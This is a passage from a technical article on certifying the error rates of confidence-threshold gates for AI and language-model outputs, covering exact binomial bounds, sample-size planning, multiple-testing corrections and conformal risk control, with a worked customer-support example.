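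Labelling more cases can lower the chance of passing, because the number of permitted errors rises only in whole steps. The company can permit no errors with either 299 or 472 cases, but the larger sample has 173 more chances to contain one. At a true error rate of 0.1 percent, the probability of passing falls from 74.1 percent with 299 cases to 62.4 percent with 472. With 473 cases, one error is permitted and the probability rises to 91.8 percent. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026), which designs tests to detect when a service has substituted one language model for another, handles such dips by defining a stable budget as the smallest sample size from which the chance of detection never again falls below the desired level. A company that can choose its sample size freely has a simpler option, which is to pick a size at which the number of permitted errors has just risen.

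### Why the margin matters more than the confidence level

For a 1 percent target, these are the fewest labels a gate needs to pass 80 percent of the time, with the permitted errors in brackets.

| True accepted error rate | δ = 5% | δ = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 473 (1) | 662 (1) |
| 0.2% | 628 (2) | 1,001 (3) |
| 0.5% | 1,941 (12) | 3,052 (18) |
| 0.8% | 13,955 (120) | about 22,800 (193) |

The test needs 40 to 65 percent more labelled cases when δ drops from 5 percent to 1 percent, and about seven times as many when the true error rate rises from 0.5 percent to 0.8 percent.

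A normal approximation explains the difference. For large samples,

n ≈ [ ( z(δ) √(α(1 − α)) + z(β) √(r(1 − r)) ) / (α − r) ]²,

where β is the tolerated chance that a good gate fails, here 20 percent, and z(x) is the number of standard deviations that a normal variable exceeds with probability x. The failure probability enters only through z(δ), which rises from 1.64 to 2.33 as δ falls from 5 to 1 percent. The margin α − r is in the denominator, and the formula squares it, so halving the margin roughly quadruples the cost. The approximation gives 1,990 cases for a true rate of 0.5 percent and 14,237 for 0.8 percent, both close to the exact values. For 0.9 percent it gives about 59,000. A gate whose true rate is exactly 1 percent passes at most 5 percent of the time, no matter how many cases the company labels.

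Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, reaches a similar conclusion about tests in which evaluators try to provoke harmful outputs from a model. Kaur asks how strongly an error-free result favours a safer model over one with twice its harm rate. With 520 prompts, the size of the widely used AdvBench benchmark, an error-free result is about 14 times as likely at a harm rate of 0.5 percent as at 1 percent. It is only 1.3 times as likely at 0.05 percent as at 0.1 percent, because the absolute gap between the rates is ten times smaller.

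Anyone planning a test therefore has to guess the true error rate, and the number of cases needed depends heavily on that guess. Bayizere (2026), in *KinyaMed*, shows this for a system that would sort Rwandan patients' messages by urgency. The system must label critical cases as routine less than 1 percent of the time. Bayizere uses a two-sided 95 percent interval, which allows a 2.5 percent chance that the upper limit falls below the true rate. A sample with no errors would need 368 cases to pass. For an 80 percent chance of passing, the test needs 720 cases if the true rate is 0.2 percent and 2,470 if it is 0.5 percent.

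Improving the gate may then be the way to get a certificate with the fewest labels. If a stricter threshold lowers the accepted error rate from 0.8 to 0.5 percent, the number of labels needed falls from 13,955 to 1,941, but the gate also refuses more drafts. The company has to choose that threshold without using the certification labels, or else account for the search over thresholds, as the next section explains.

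Sometimes no affordable number of labels is enough. In *Adapt or Calibrate?*, Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi (2026) tested nine confidence scores for five models that answer questions about medical images. With 1,000 labelled questions from one dataset, half of them used to retrain the score, they certified 37.6 percent of answers at a 20 percent error target. At 10 percent they obtained no certificate that covered the five models together, and at 5 percent they certified nothing. Their method also corrects for searching over 100 thresholds, so these results are somewhat worse than a single fixed gate would get. But the models were wrong on roughly 40 to 60 percent of questions, depending on the dataset, and a score would have to separate right from wrong answers very well to leave a group with an error rate clearly below 5 percent.

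### Which cases count

The sample sizes above count only accepted cases. If the gate accepts 20 percent of the support desk's drafts, the desk needs to label about 1,495 random drafts to get an average of 299 accepted ones. Because the number accepted varies, a sample of that size reaches 299 only about half the time. For a 95 percent chance, the desk needs about 1,630 drafts. Priye and colleagues warn that planning with the average can be badly misleading. In their example, a gate never makes errors, accepts half of all traffic and needs 29 accepted cases to certify a 10 percent target. A sample of 58 cases contains 29 accepted ones on average, but has only a 55 percent chance of containing at least 29.

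Once the gate is frozen, the company can avoid both problems. Scoring a draft takes almost no work compared with having a person check it, so the company can score incoming drafts automatically, set aside those that pass, and draw exactly 299 of them at random for labelling. These are a random sample of accepted drafts, which is all the binomial calculation requires. At 20 percent coverage this saves four labels out of five, and at 2 percent coverage it would save 49 out of 50.

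The drawback is that the company learns nothing about refused drafts, so it cannot tell how many good answers the gate withholds and has no data to certify a lower threshold later. It can still use its existing labels for a higher threshold, as long as nobody chose that threshold by looking at them, because the labelled answers that pass the stricter gate are then a random sample of what that gate would accept.

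Cases also have to be independent to count in full. Bayizere's evaluation set had 17,942 rows, but a program had generated all of them from nine sentences by varying the greetings and other surrounding text. Bayizere concludes that the set supports no verdict, and says that the planned sample sizes are also optimistic because they ignore such clustering. Khanmohammadi and colleagues measured how much this mistake can matter. They had five models answer every question, and several models tend to fail on the same hard questions. For one score, at a 20 percent error target, they could certify 26.9 percent of answers when they treated the five answers to a question as independent, but only 6.0 percent when they treated each question as one case. On held-out questions, the threshold from the first calculation had an average error rate of 20.9 percent per question, above the limit it was supposed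 to guarantee.

### Certifying many groups at once

A single certificate for all accepted traffic can hide a group with a high error rate, as the customs questions showed. The company can instead certify each of J groups separately. If it tests each group at level δ/J, then by the union bound all the certificates are true together with probability at least 1 − δ.

Priye and colleagues calculate how many labelled cases this requires for a 10 percent error target, a true error rate of 5 percent, δ = 5 percent overall and an 80 percent pass probability in each group.

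| Groups | Accepted cases per group | Accepted cases in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 179 | 179 |
| 5 | 287 | 1,435 |
| 50 | 450 | 22,500 |
| 500 | 600 | 300,000 |

The number of labelled cases needed per group rises slowly because it depends on the logarithm of J, but the total rises quickly because every group needs its own sample. The margin again affects the number needed much more than the stricter failure probability does. With 50 groups, raising the true error rate from 5 to 9 percent increases the number needed per group from 450 to 13,407.

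For the support desk's 1 percent target, splitting δ among 50 groups raises the minimum number of labelled cases per group from 299 to 688, even if none of them is an error. With an 80 percent chance of passing for each group, about ten of the 50 will fail on average. If the samples are independent, the chance that all 50 pass is about 1 in 70,000.

A developer who cannot label enough cases for this can merge some groups before certifying them. The main part of Priye and colleagues' study is about which merges let the gate serve the most certified traffic. Their planner sorts the groups by estimated reliability and cuts the list into a chosen number of consecutive blocks. It scores each block by its share of traffic times its probability of passing certification, and picks the cuts with the highest total score. The developer then tests the chosen blocks on a separate sample, so a poor plan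 can reduce coverage but cannot invalidate the certificates.

In simulations where the planner knew the true error rates, it certified on average 15.7 percentage points more of the traffic than a simple baseline that balanced the amount of data in each block. When it had to estimate the rates from a limited number of labels, the advantage shrank to 0.5 points, partly because a planner that searches for the blocks with the best estimates tends to pick those whose estimates are too favorable by chance.

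Priye and colleagues recovered some of the loss by splitting the planning labels in two. They used one half to produce eight candidate groupings and the other half to choose among them. In a second set of simulations, this gained an average of 6.0 points over the same baseline, but the gains were very uneven, with a median of only about 0.15 points. Against groupings built from a random order of the groups, the average gain was 2.1 points and the median was zero. On real data, where language models sorted user requests by intent, the method beat the balanced baseline in 59 of 60 comparisons.

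Giving a larger share of δ to groups that are close to passing also helps. This added 3.8 points of coverage on average when the error rates were known, and 1.1 points when they were estimated. The certificates remain valid if the developer fixes the shares in advance and the shares add up to no more than δ.

These coverage figures don't account for whether a merged block makes sense to users. On a dataset whose intents belong to 18 named scenarios, forbidding merges across scenarios reduced certified coverage by 17 to 25 points. Much of the planner's gain therefore came from blocks that would mean little to a user. At the support desk, a joint certificate for passwords and deliveries may be useful, but one that pools customs questions with passwords would hide the errors that led the company to certify groups separately.

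### A labelling plan for the support desk

Suppose the company wants a single certificate for all accepted answers, with a 1 percent target and δ = 5 percent. Based on records from an earlier version of the gate, it estimates that the true error rate is about 0.2 percent, but thinks it could be as high as 0.5 percent. To plan for 0.5 percent, it could label 1,941 accepted answers and allow up to 12 errors. If the true rate is 0.2 percent, that is about three times as many labels as it needs.

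Two planned tests are a better fit. The company gives each of them half of δ, or 2.5 percent, so it can use the sample sizes that Bayizere calculated. Before it labels anything, it writes down the following:

- the frozen model, score and threshold, and what counts as a wrong answer
- the sampling rule, which here is a random draw from four weeks of accepted drafts with at most one per customer
- the size and pass mark of both tests.

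| Test | Accepted answers labelled so far | Errors permitted | Passes if true rate is 0.2% | Passes if true rate is 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 720 | 2 | 82% | 30% |
| Second | 2,470 | 15 | over 99.9% | about 82% |

If the first 720 answers contain two errors or fewer, the company issues its certificate and stops. Otherwise it labels another 1,750 and applies the second test to all 2,470. It can reuse the first 720 because each test alone passes a bad gate with probability at most 2.5 percent, so by the union bound the chance that either does is at most 5 percent. On average this plan uses about 1,030 labels if the true error rate is 0.2 percent. At 0.5 percent it uses about 1,940, the same as the single large test. At three minutes per answer, checking the first 720 takes 36 hours.

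The 5 percent guarantee in the table for δ = 5 percent no longer holds if the company labels 299 answers and then keeps adding more until the gate passes at some row. As the previous section showed, a second try at 473 cases raises the chance of passing a gate at the 1 percent limit to about 7.6 percent. Further tries at 628 and 773 cases raise it to 10.7 percent. If the company could keep adding cases and testing forever, such a gate would be certain to pass eventually, because its observed error rate keeps fluctuating and at some point dips far enough below 1 percent. Other bounds stay valid even if a team checks the results after every label. *CITE* (2026) develops this kind of "anytime-valid" inference for repeated answers from a language model, and a later section describes the betting methods behind some of these bounds.

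Suppose the second test fails too, with 18 errors in 2,470 answers. The observed error rate is 0.73 percent, so the gate may well meet the target, but the company cannot certify that it does. The exact upper bound for 18 errors at δ = 2.5 percent is about 1.15 percent. The company can still state that limit with its original 95 percent confidence, because the bound is valid whatever the target was. A customer who would accept a 1.2 percent error rate could use the gate as it is.

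If the company needs 1 percent, it has to change the gate, for instance by raising the threshold. It can study the 18 errors to decide how, but those answers then become planning data, so the new gate needs a fresh certification sample. The new gate also needs a fresh share of δ. If a company tests ten successive gates at 5 percent each and all are slightly worse than the target, the chance that at least one gets a certificate can reach 40 percent.

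A company that expects several rounds can give the first gate half of δ, the second a quarter, the third an eighth and so on, which keeps the total below 5 percent however many gates it tries. Each later round requires relatively few extra cases. With one test per gate and a 1 percent target, the minimum if no errors are found is 368 cases in the first round, 437 in the second and 505 in the third.

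## Choosing the acceptance threshold without losing the guarantee

The support desk plan tests a single gate at a threshold chosen in advance. In practice, the company would like to label one sample, see how many errors each threshold lets through, and pick the threshold that accepts the most answers.

Suppose it scores 5,000 random drafts and labels the 1,000 that score at least 0.90. It then counts errors at five thresholds and compares them with the pass marks for a 1 percent target.

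| Threshold | Accepted | Wrong | Errors permitted, δ = 5% | Errors permitted, δ = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 320 | 0 | 0 | sample too small |
| 0.96 | 480 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.94 | 650 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.92 | 800 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 0.90 | 1,000 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

The most permissive threshold that passes at δ = 5 percent is 0.90. The company can't issue a 5 percent certificate for it on this evidence, because it tested five thresholds and so had five chances to find one that passed.

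### How searching produces false passes

Imagine twenty gates, all with accepted error rates just above 1 percent, and test each one on its own independent sample. Each gate passes with a probability of up to 5 percent. The chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64 percent,

and that is the gate the company would deploy.

Testing several thresholds on a single score carries less risk of a false pass than this because the samples are nested. Every answer accepted at 0.98 is also accepted at 0.90, so the tests tend to pass or fail together. Lowering the threshold adds cases to the accepted sample, so if the error rate is just above 1 percent at every score level, the earlier figures for a team that keeps adding labels also apply. The chance of a false pass is 7.6 percent with two thresholds and 10.7 percent with four, compared with 9.8 and 18.5 percent for independent samples. Nesting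 slows the growth of the risk, but with enough labels and thresholds, a bad gate will still pass at one of them.

Many developers skip the bound and choose the most permissive threshold whose observed error rate meets the target. The observed rate at that threshold is about equal to the target, so the true rate is above the target about half the time. Zhou and Wang (2026), in *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification*, simulated this rule with 200 labelled cases and a 5 percent target, and its error rate exceeded the target in 49 to 73 percent of trials. Brom (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, tested the rule on models that choose among options supplied by the caller. It failed to keep the error rate within the limit at the required reliability in 147 of 190 evaluations.

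Using the exact bound at each threshold without correcting for the search is much safer, but it does not prove that the selected threshold meets the guarantee. *Symmetry-Aware Likelihood-Orbit Aggregation for Selective Left-Right Claim Verification* (2026) scans thresholds this way and claims no guarantee for the result.

### Choosing on one sample and certifying on another

The simplest remedy is to use the table only for planning. The company chooses a threshold by any method, fixes it, and then draws a fresh certification sample. Because the new labels did not influence the choice, the exact binomial bound applies at the full 5 percent.

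This requires a second round of labelling, and the threshold may fail it. At a threshold of 0.90, the observed error rate is 0.4 percent. If that is also the true rate, a fresh sample of 1,000 accepted answers has only a 63 percent chance of containing four or fewer errors. The true rate is probably somewhat higher, because searching for the best-looking threshold favours thresholds that had few errors in the planning sample by chance. It therefore makes sense to choose a threshold with some margin.

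### Sharing the failure probability over a fixed grid

A company can use the same labels to choose a threshold and certify it if it lists m thresholds before seeing the labels and tests each at level δ/m. The chance that any threshold with too high an error rate passes is then at most δ by the union bound, so the company can use any threshold that passes. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* includes a guarantee of this kind for language-model answers.

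With five thresholds, each test has δ = 1 percent. The last column of the table shows that none of the support desk's thresholds passes. Even an error-free sample now has to satisfy

n ≥ ln(m/δ) / −ln(1 − α).

| Candidate rules | Error-free accepted cases needed, 1% target, δ = 5% |
|---|---|
| 1 | 299 |
| 5 | 459 |
| 20 | 597 |
| 100 | 757 |
| 315 | 871 |

The requirement grows only with the logarithm of m, so a company with plenty of labels can use a long list. With few labels, a long list can make a certificate impossible.

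*ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) compares five scores for an image classifier on CIFAR-10, with 21 thresholds per score and three sample sizes, for a total of 315 rules. To be certified at a 5 percent target, a rule must accept at least 171 cases, even if none of them is an error. With 250 labelled images, a gate based on the entropy of the classifier's output accepted 178 without an error, which gave an upper bound of 4.8 percent on its error rate. Two of the five scores, both based on distances between images in the network's internal representation, had no threshold that could be certified. With 1,000 labelled images, the entropy gate met the target despite 15 errors among 846 accepted images. On new images it accepted 85 percent and got 2.05 percent of those wrong, well below the target, partly because the correction for 315 rules is strict.

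The union bound doesn't require the tests to be independent, so it still holds when thresholds are nested or samples overlap. But the count must include every candidate tried. Gogulapati counted all the scores and sample sizes as well as the thresholds, and set the thresholds using separate images. A team that tries three prompts with 20 thresholds each must count 60 candidates, even if it reports only the best prompt.

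Zhou and Wang use every score in the labelled sample as a candidate threshold, and divide δ by the sample size. This creates a small problem because the case whose score sets the threshold is not a random draw from the accepted traffic. If no scores are tied, leaving that case out of the count solves the problem. A coarse grid of thresholds fixed in advance also avoids it, and divides δ among fewer candidates.

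### Testing from strict to lenient

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) treats the choice of a threshold as a multiple-testing problem. For each candidate threshold, the null hypothesis is that its error rate exceeds α. When outputs are labelled right or wrong, the p-value is F(k; n, α), the probability of k or fewer errors in n outputs if the error rate is exactly α. This p-value is at most δ if and only if the exact binomial upper bound on the error rate, at confidence 1 − δ, is at most α.

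Any procedure that limits the chance of even one false rejection will then give a valid set of thresholds. The union bound is one option, but *fixed-sequence testing* usually wastes less of δ:

1. Fix an order for the thresholds before looking at the labels, normally from strict to lenient.
2. Test the first threshold at the full δ.
3. If it passes, test the next one, again at the full δ.
4. Stop at the first failure and use the last threshold that passed.

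Repeated tests at δ = 5 percent keep the total chance of certifying a bad gate to at most 5 percent. The true error rates, not the labels, determine which threshold in the sequence is the first with an error rate above α. The procedure can certify a bad gate only if that threshold passes its test, which has probability at most δ, so later tests cannot add to the risk.

At the support desk, the thresholds 0.98, 0.96 and 0.94 pass and 0.92 fails, so the company uses 0.94. It must ignore the pass at 0.90 because the fixed sequence stops at the first failure. This method certified 650 of the 1,000 labelled answers' worth of traffic, or 13 percent coverage, while the union bound certified nothing.

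If the first test fails, the whole procedure ends. At a 1 percent target and δ = 5 percent, that test always fails when the starting threshold accepts fewer than 299 cases, even if every answer is correct. Starting with exactly 299 is also risky, because even a gate with a tenth of the tolerated error rate fails about one time in four. The company can use unlabelled traffic to find a starting threshold that will accept enough cases. Brom instead skips thresholds that accept too few cases to pass even without errors, using the scores but not the labels to decide which to skip.

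Fixed sequences are now common for language models and similar systems. *ThinkJev* (2026) uses one with exact bounds at target error rates from 1 to 10 percent, and sets the sample size by counting groups of related questions instead of single questions.

### When a stricter gate has a higher error rate

A stricter threshold can raise the error rate among accepted outputs, as in the earlier support desk figures. This happens when a system makes some of its mistakes with very high confidence.

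Suppose the support desk finds two errors among its 350 highest-scoring answers and no others among all 1,000. A fixed sequence that starts with those 350 fails at its first test, even though the company could easily have certified the threshold of 0.90 with two errors in 1,000 if it had chosen that threshold beforehand. The sequence certifies less than it could in such cases, but it is still valid, because the argument about the first bad threshold does not require error rates to fall in order.

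Angelopoulos and colleagues therefore allow several starting points. With L starts, each path is tested at level δ/L, and the union bound keeps the chance of any false pass within δ. *I-CALM* (2026) applies this version to language-model answers. If the desk had planned starts at both 0.98 and 0.90, each at 2.5 percent, the 0.90 threshold would pass with two errors in 1,000. But on the data in the first table both paths would fail, because 320 error-free cases are too few at 2.5 percent and four errors in 1,000 have a p-value of 2.9 percent. Extra starts help only if a team has reason to expect the highest thresholds to fail their tests.

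An earlier method, *risk-controlling prediction sets*, assumes that errors become rarer as the system becomes more cautious. *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2021) considers systems that return a set of possible answers, such as several diagnoses for one scan. A larger set is more likely to contain the right answer, so the loss never rises as the sets grow. The procedure computes an upper bound on the risk at each setting, then picks the least cautious setting for which that bound and the bounds for all more cautious settings are below α. If the true risk never rises with caution, it crosses α at a single point. The procedure can then choose a setting with risk above α only if the bound at that point fails, which has probability at most δ.

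The joint error rate is monotone in this way, but the accepted error rate can rise and fall. Einbinder and colleagues showed that, on a grid with a fixed order, the procedure of Bates and colleagues is the same as fixed-sequence testing, so it also controls non-monotone risks such as the accepted error rate.

Other proofs do use monotonicity. *Data-Adaptive Tradeoffs among Multiple Risks in Distribution-Free Prediction* (2024) uses it to derive bounds that hold for a range of thresholds at once, so a user can weigh one risk against another after seeing the data. The standard proof of conformal risk control, the subject of the next section, also depends on monotonicity.

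### Selection with guaranteed risk, and a gap in its proof

Geifman and El-Yaniv's 2017 method, *selection with guaranteed risk*, came before all of these. It sorts m labelled cases by score and uses binary search to look for a threshold, computing the exact bound at each candidate. If the bound is below the target, it tries a more lenient threshold next, and otherwise a stricter one. The search takes k = ⌈log₂ m⌉ rounds, and each round uses the bound at δ/k.

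Geifman and El-Yaniv ran the procedure with δ = 0.1 percent on a network that classified about 94 percent of CIFAR-10 images correctly. They used about 5,000 labelled images to set the threshold. With a 2 percent target error rate, the gate accepted 85 percent of new images, and the network misclassified 1.5 percent of the accepted ones. With a 5 percent target, the gate accepted 96 percent, and the error rate was 4.9 percent. On ImageNet, a much larger collection with a thousand categories, they reported a guaranteed 2 percent error rate while accepting almost 60 percent of images, counting an answer as correct if the right category was among the network's top five.

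The proof applies the exact bound to each round's gate as though that gate were fixed, then uses a union bound to add up the k failure probabilities. The union bound is valid, but the exact bound assumes a fixed gate, and from the second round onwards earlier labels determine the gate's threshold.

In round two the search may test either of two thresholds. Each has a probability of up to δ/k of a misleadingly low bound, and because the choice between them depends on the labels, the search could in principle favor whichever one is misleading. The proof therefore has to allow for a probability of 2δ/k in that round, 4δ/k in the next, and so on. With 5,000 cases and 13 rounds, the search can reach essentially every threshold in the sample, so a correction that is safe without further assumptions would divide δ by 5,000 instead of 13. At a 1 percent target and δ = 0.1 percent, this raises the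 minimum number of accepted cases needed, even with no errors among them, from 943 to 1,535.

The smaller correction, δ/k, is valid at least when the grid is fixed in advance and the accepted error rate never rises with the threshold. A search guided by the true error rates would move to a more lenient threshold after every good gate and to a stricter one after every bad gate. Its path would contain at most k thresholds and would not depend on the labels. The real search can leave this path in two ways. If it fails a good gate, every threshold it tests afterwards is stricter and therefore also good. If it passes a bad gate, that is a false pass at one of the thresholds on the path, and the chance of any such pass is at most k × δ/k = δ. Without monotonicity, this argument does not hold, because a threshold stricter than a good one may be bad.

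The search must also return the last threshold that passed. As printed, the 2017 algorithm instead returns the last threshold it tested, whose bound may exceed the target.

The published CIFAR-10 error bounds are also too low for the stated δ at all six targets. For the 1 percent target, the gate accepted 3,911 images, or 78.22 percent of the labelled sample, with about 31 errors, an observed error rate of 0.79 percent. The paper reports an upper bound of 0.99 percent, but the exact bound at δ = 0.1 percent is about 1.3 percent, or 1.5 percent after dividing δ by 13. A bound of 0.99 percent would have a failure probability of around 12 percent. The gates may well have met their targets, as the results on new images suggest, but these samples don't establish that with 99.9 percent confidence.

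Later researchers have kept using the 2017 correction. For example, *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), on identifying molecules from mass spectra, repeats the binary search and its division by log₂ n unchanged. Brom's experiments suggest that the method rarely certifies bad gates in practice.

### How the rules compare on the same data

Brom treated 2,000 labelled requests to a voice assistant as the entire population, so the true error rate of every threshold was known. Brom then applied each rule to 1,000 cases drawn from that population to choose a threshold, and repeated this 10,000 times. The table gives results for a 1 percent error target at δ = 5 percent. Each cell shows the average number of requests accepted per 1,000, followed by the share of samples that led to a gate with a true error rate above the target.

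| Rule | Jev, Portuguese | Fine-tuned Laya, Portuguese | Laya typed-decisions, English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed error rate only | 848; 38.6% | 953; 40.8% | 631; 53.4% |
| Most lenient passing threshold, uncorrected | 400; 1.4% | 879; 2.0% | 344; 3.4% |
| Fixed sequence | 338; 1.4% | 851; 1.9% | 214; 1.2% |
| 2017 binary search | 156; 0.2% | 776; 0.2% | 1; 0.0% |

Jev and Laya are models of the kind described earlier. Most of the improvement comes from using a bound at all. The fixed sequence also accepts more than the binary search in every column. For Jev, even the fixed sequence often certifies nothing, because the model rounds its probabilities and gives about three quarters of its answers a score of exactly 1.00. In one half of the Portuguese data, four of 728 such answers were wrong, which gives an exact bound of about 1.25 percent. No threshold can be stricter than 1.00, so a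 gate with those results fails its first test.

The uncorrected scan did well enough in this experiment that a developer might reasonably ask why a proof is needed. Brom's version uses a Bayesian bound with a uniform prior, which is nearly the same as the exact bound. It stayed within the 5 percent limit in all 24 combinations of system, target and sample size. It also tended to accept more outputs than the fixed sequence, although the differences were not statistically clear after correction for the number of comparisons.

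Brom answers that the scan's extra failures all occur in samples where it picks a different threshold from the fixed sequence. In three of the 24 combinations, those samples led to much higher coverage than the others, and between 17 and 98 percent of them produced a gate whose error rate exceeded the target. This happens when the error rate stays close to the target over a wide range of thresholds, so a lucky sample can lead the scan to a threshold that accepts many more outputs. Both rules can be run on the same labels, and a large gap between their thresholds is a sign that the scan's gate may exceed the target. A company that has promised its customers a certificate should use the fixed sequence.

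### Certifying coverage together with the error rate

Any of these procedures may return a gate that accepts very little. Yu and Liu (2026), in *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control*, jointly certify that the accepted error rate is at most α, that coverage is at least a chosen floor, and that the gate's usefulness, after subtracting a penalty for each refusal, is above a computed limit.

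The accepted error rate is a ratio, and both its parts vary with the sample. Yu and Liu avoid estimating the ratio by giving each case the value

Z = A(L − α),

where A is 1 for an accepted case and 0 for a refused one, and L is its loss. The average of Z over all traffic equals coverage × (accepted error rate − α). If that average is zero or less and coverage is positive, the accepted error rate meets the target. They bound the average of Z with an empirical Bernstein inequality, coverage with a Clopper-Pearson lower limit, and usefulness with another Bernstein bound. A union bound covers all three at every candidate on a fixed grid. The procedure then picks the most useful candidate that passes, or reports that none does.

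The method handles graded losses without assuming they are monotone, but it needs a lot of data at strict targets. With 20 candidate thresholds, a coverage floor of 10 percent and δ = 5 percent, its theorem requires at least 3,027 random cases. For the support desk's 1 percent target at 20 percent coverage, the Bernstein bound needs about 12,900 random drafts, of which about 2,600 are accepted, even with no errors. The exact bound with a union over the same 20 thresholds needs 597 accepted answers, but it certifies only the error rate. In Yu and Liu's experiments, their method extended the range of certifiable acceptance rates by 22 percentage points over a method based on Hoeffding's inequality on one image-segmentation dataset, but had no advantage on another.

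For right-or-wrong labels, the company can certify both the error rate and the coverage more cheaply with tools it already has. Coverage depends only on scores, so measuring it requires no labelling. The company runs its fixed sequence at δ = 2.5 percent, freezes the resulting threshold, and scores a fresh random sample of 10,000 drafts. If 2,000 of them pass, the exact lower limit on coverage at the remaining 2.5 percent is about 19.2 percent. With probability at least 95 percent, the procedure makes no false statement about the error rate or the coverage.

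## Conformal risk control and guarantees that hold on average

Conformal risk control gives the weaker, on-average guarantee introduced earlier, that the expected loss on the next case is at most α, but it can work with about a third as many labels as a high-probability certificate needs.

### The threshold rule

Let Lᵢ(t) be the loss that labelled case i would cause at threshold t. Angelopoulos and colleagues require that the labelled cases and the next case are exchangeable, that no loss ever rises as the threshold gets stricter, that no loss exceeds some limit B, and that every loss is at most α at the strictest setting. If R̂(t) is the average loss over the n labelled cases, the rule picks the lowest threshold for which

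n/(n+1) × R̂(t) + B/(n+1) ≤ α.

The left side is the average loss over n + 1 cases, assuming the next case has the largest possible loss. If no threshold qualifies, the rule uses the strictest one.

The joint error rate fits these conditions. A draft has a loss of 1 if the gate accepts it and it is wrong, and 0 otherwise, so raising the threshold can only turn a 1 into a 0. With k accepted errors among n labelled drafts, the condition becomes

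(k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α.

For a 1 percent target, 99 random drafts are enough if k is zero. The gate then accepts every draft that scores above the highest-scoring wrong answer in the sample. With 98 drafts, the left side is at least 1/99, which exceeds 1 percent, so the gate must refuse every draft.

The exact binomial bound can also limit the joint error rate. When it permits no accepted errors, it gives the same threshold, just above the highest-scoring wrong answer, but it requires 299 random drafts at δ = 5 percent.

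### Why the rule works

The proof for 99 labelled drafts starts by adding the next draft to make 100. The gate makes an error on the next draft only if that draft is wrong and scores higher than every wrong draft among the 99. At most one of the 100 drafts can be wrong and score higher than all the other wrong ones. Since every order of the drafts is equally likely, the next draft is that one with probability at most 1/100.

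The general proof has four steps.

1. Imagine that the company also knew the next case's loss. Let t′ be the lowest threshold at which the average loss over all n + 1 cases is at most α.
2. The threshold t′ depends on the n + 1 cases but not on their order. Given those cases, the next one is equally likely to be any of them, so its expected loss at t′ equals their average, which is at most α.
3. The company doesn't know the next loss, so the rule assumes the worst value, B. Any threshold that passes with B would also pass with the real loss, so the rule's threshold t̂ is at least as strict as t′.
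4. Losses never rise as the threshold gets stricter, so the loss at t̂ is no higher than the loss at t′, and its expected value is also at most α.

Angelopoulos and colleagues also prove that the rule is not much stricter than it needs to be. The expected loss is at least α − 2B/(n + 1) if the cases are independent and the losses are non-negative and don't jump at predictable thresholds.

### How far one gate can miss the target

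If no two scores are equal, the joint error rate of the gate from 99 drafts exceeds x only if the sample contains none of the highest-scoring wrong answers that together make up a share x of traffic. The chance of that is (1 − x)⁹⁹, which is 37 percent for x = 1 percent and 13.5 percent for x = 2 percent, although the average error rate over all samples is almost exactly 1 percent.

The same reasoning applies to larger samples. These figures hold for any score without ties, as long as the model's overall error rate is well above 2 percent.

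| Random drafts labelled | Accepted errors permitted, on average | Accepted errors permitted, exact bound at δ = 5% | Gate exceeds 1% | Gate exceeds 1.5% | Gate exceeds 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 0 | sample too small | 37% | 22% | 13.5% |
| 999 | 9 | 4 | 46% | 7% | 0.5% |
| 9,999 | 99 | 83 | 49% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |

The last three columns describe gates from the on-average rule. With more labels, a gate's error rate rarely exceeds the target by much, but the chance that it exceeds the target at all rises towards one half, because the rule aims for an average at the target. A company with 9,999 labels might reasonably accept this, since its gate's error rate will almost certainly stay below 1.5 percent.

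In experiments with graded losses, the spread of results also narrows with more labelled data. Angelopoulos and colleagues used 1,000 labelled images to keep a segmentation model from missing more than 10 percent of tumour pixels on average. Over 1,000 random splits, the mean share missed was 9.87 percent, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. On a different task, with 30,000 labelled images and a 5 percent target, the standard deviation was 0.11 points.

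### Conformal abstention for language models

*Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues, 2024) describes an early application to language models. The system has Google's Gemini Pro answer a question several times, then asks the same model which answers agree. Each answer's score is the number of other answers that match it, and the system replies "I don't know" if the highest score is below the threshold. The comparison takes the question into account, so "London" and "Paris" can count as matching answers to a request to name any European capital.

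The loss is 1 when the system answers incorrectly, so the guarantee limits wrong answers as a share of all questions, including those the system declines. On a dataset with long responses, the method declined far fewer questions than methods using scores based on the model's word probabilities. On short trivia answers, they did about equally well. Neither the agreement score nor the calibration can identify a question on which the model consistently gives the same wrong answer.

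Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues note that users usually want a guarantee that holds with high probability, and give two ways to get one from a guarantee on the average. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity with mean α exceeds α/δ with probability at most δ. At δ = 5 percent, a 1 percent average therefore only rules out joint error rates above 20 percent. To rule out rates above 1 percent, the company would have to set the rule's target to 0.05 percent, which requires at least 1,999 labels.

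The other conversion splits the labels into three parts, calibrates a threshold on each, and uses the strictest. The final gate is bad only if all three thresholds are bad. This reduces the minimum to 813 labels, but the exact bound needs only 299, so a company that wants a guarantee that holds with high probability should use the exact bound from the start.

### Why the accepted error rate does not fit

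To control the accepted error rate on average, the company can start from the same condition as Yu and Liu:

E[ A(E − α) ] ≤ 0,

where A again marks accepted cases and the E inside the brackets is 1 for a wrong output and 0 for a correct one.

At a 1 percent target, each accepted wrong answer adds 0.99 to the total and each accepted correct answer subtracts 0.01. Excluding a wrong answer with a stricter threshold lowers that answer's contribution from 0.99 to 0, but excluding a correct one raises its contribution from −0.01 to 0. Losses can now rise with the threshold, so step 4 of the proof fails.

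Angelopoulos and colleagues offer a general fix that replaces each case's loss at a given threshold with its highest loss at that threshold or any stricter one. This restores monotonicity, but here it removes the credit for correct answers, because each one's loss is 0 at any threshold strict enough for the gate to refuse it. Nothing then offsets the B/(n + 1) term, so the rule refuses everything.

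### The linear expectation constraint

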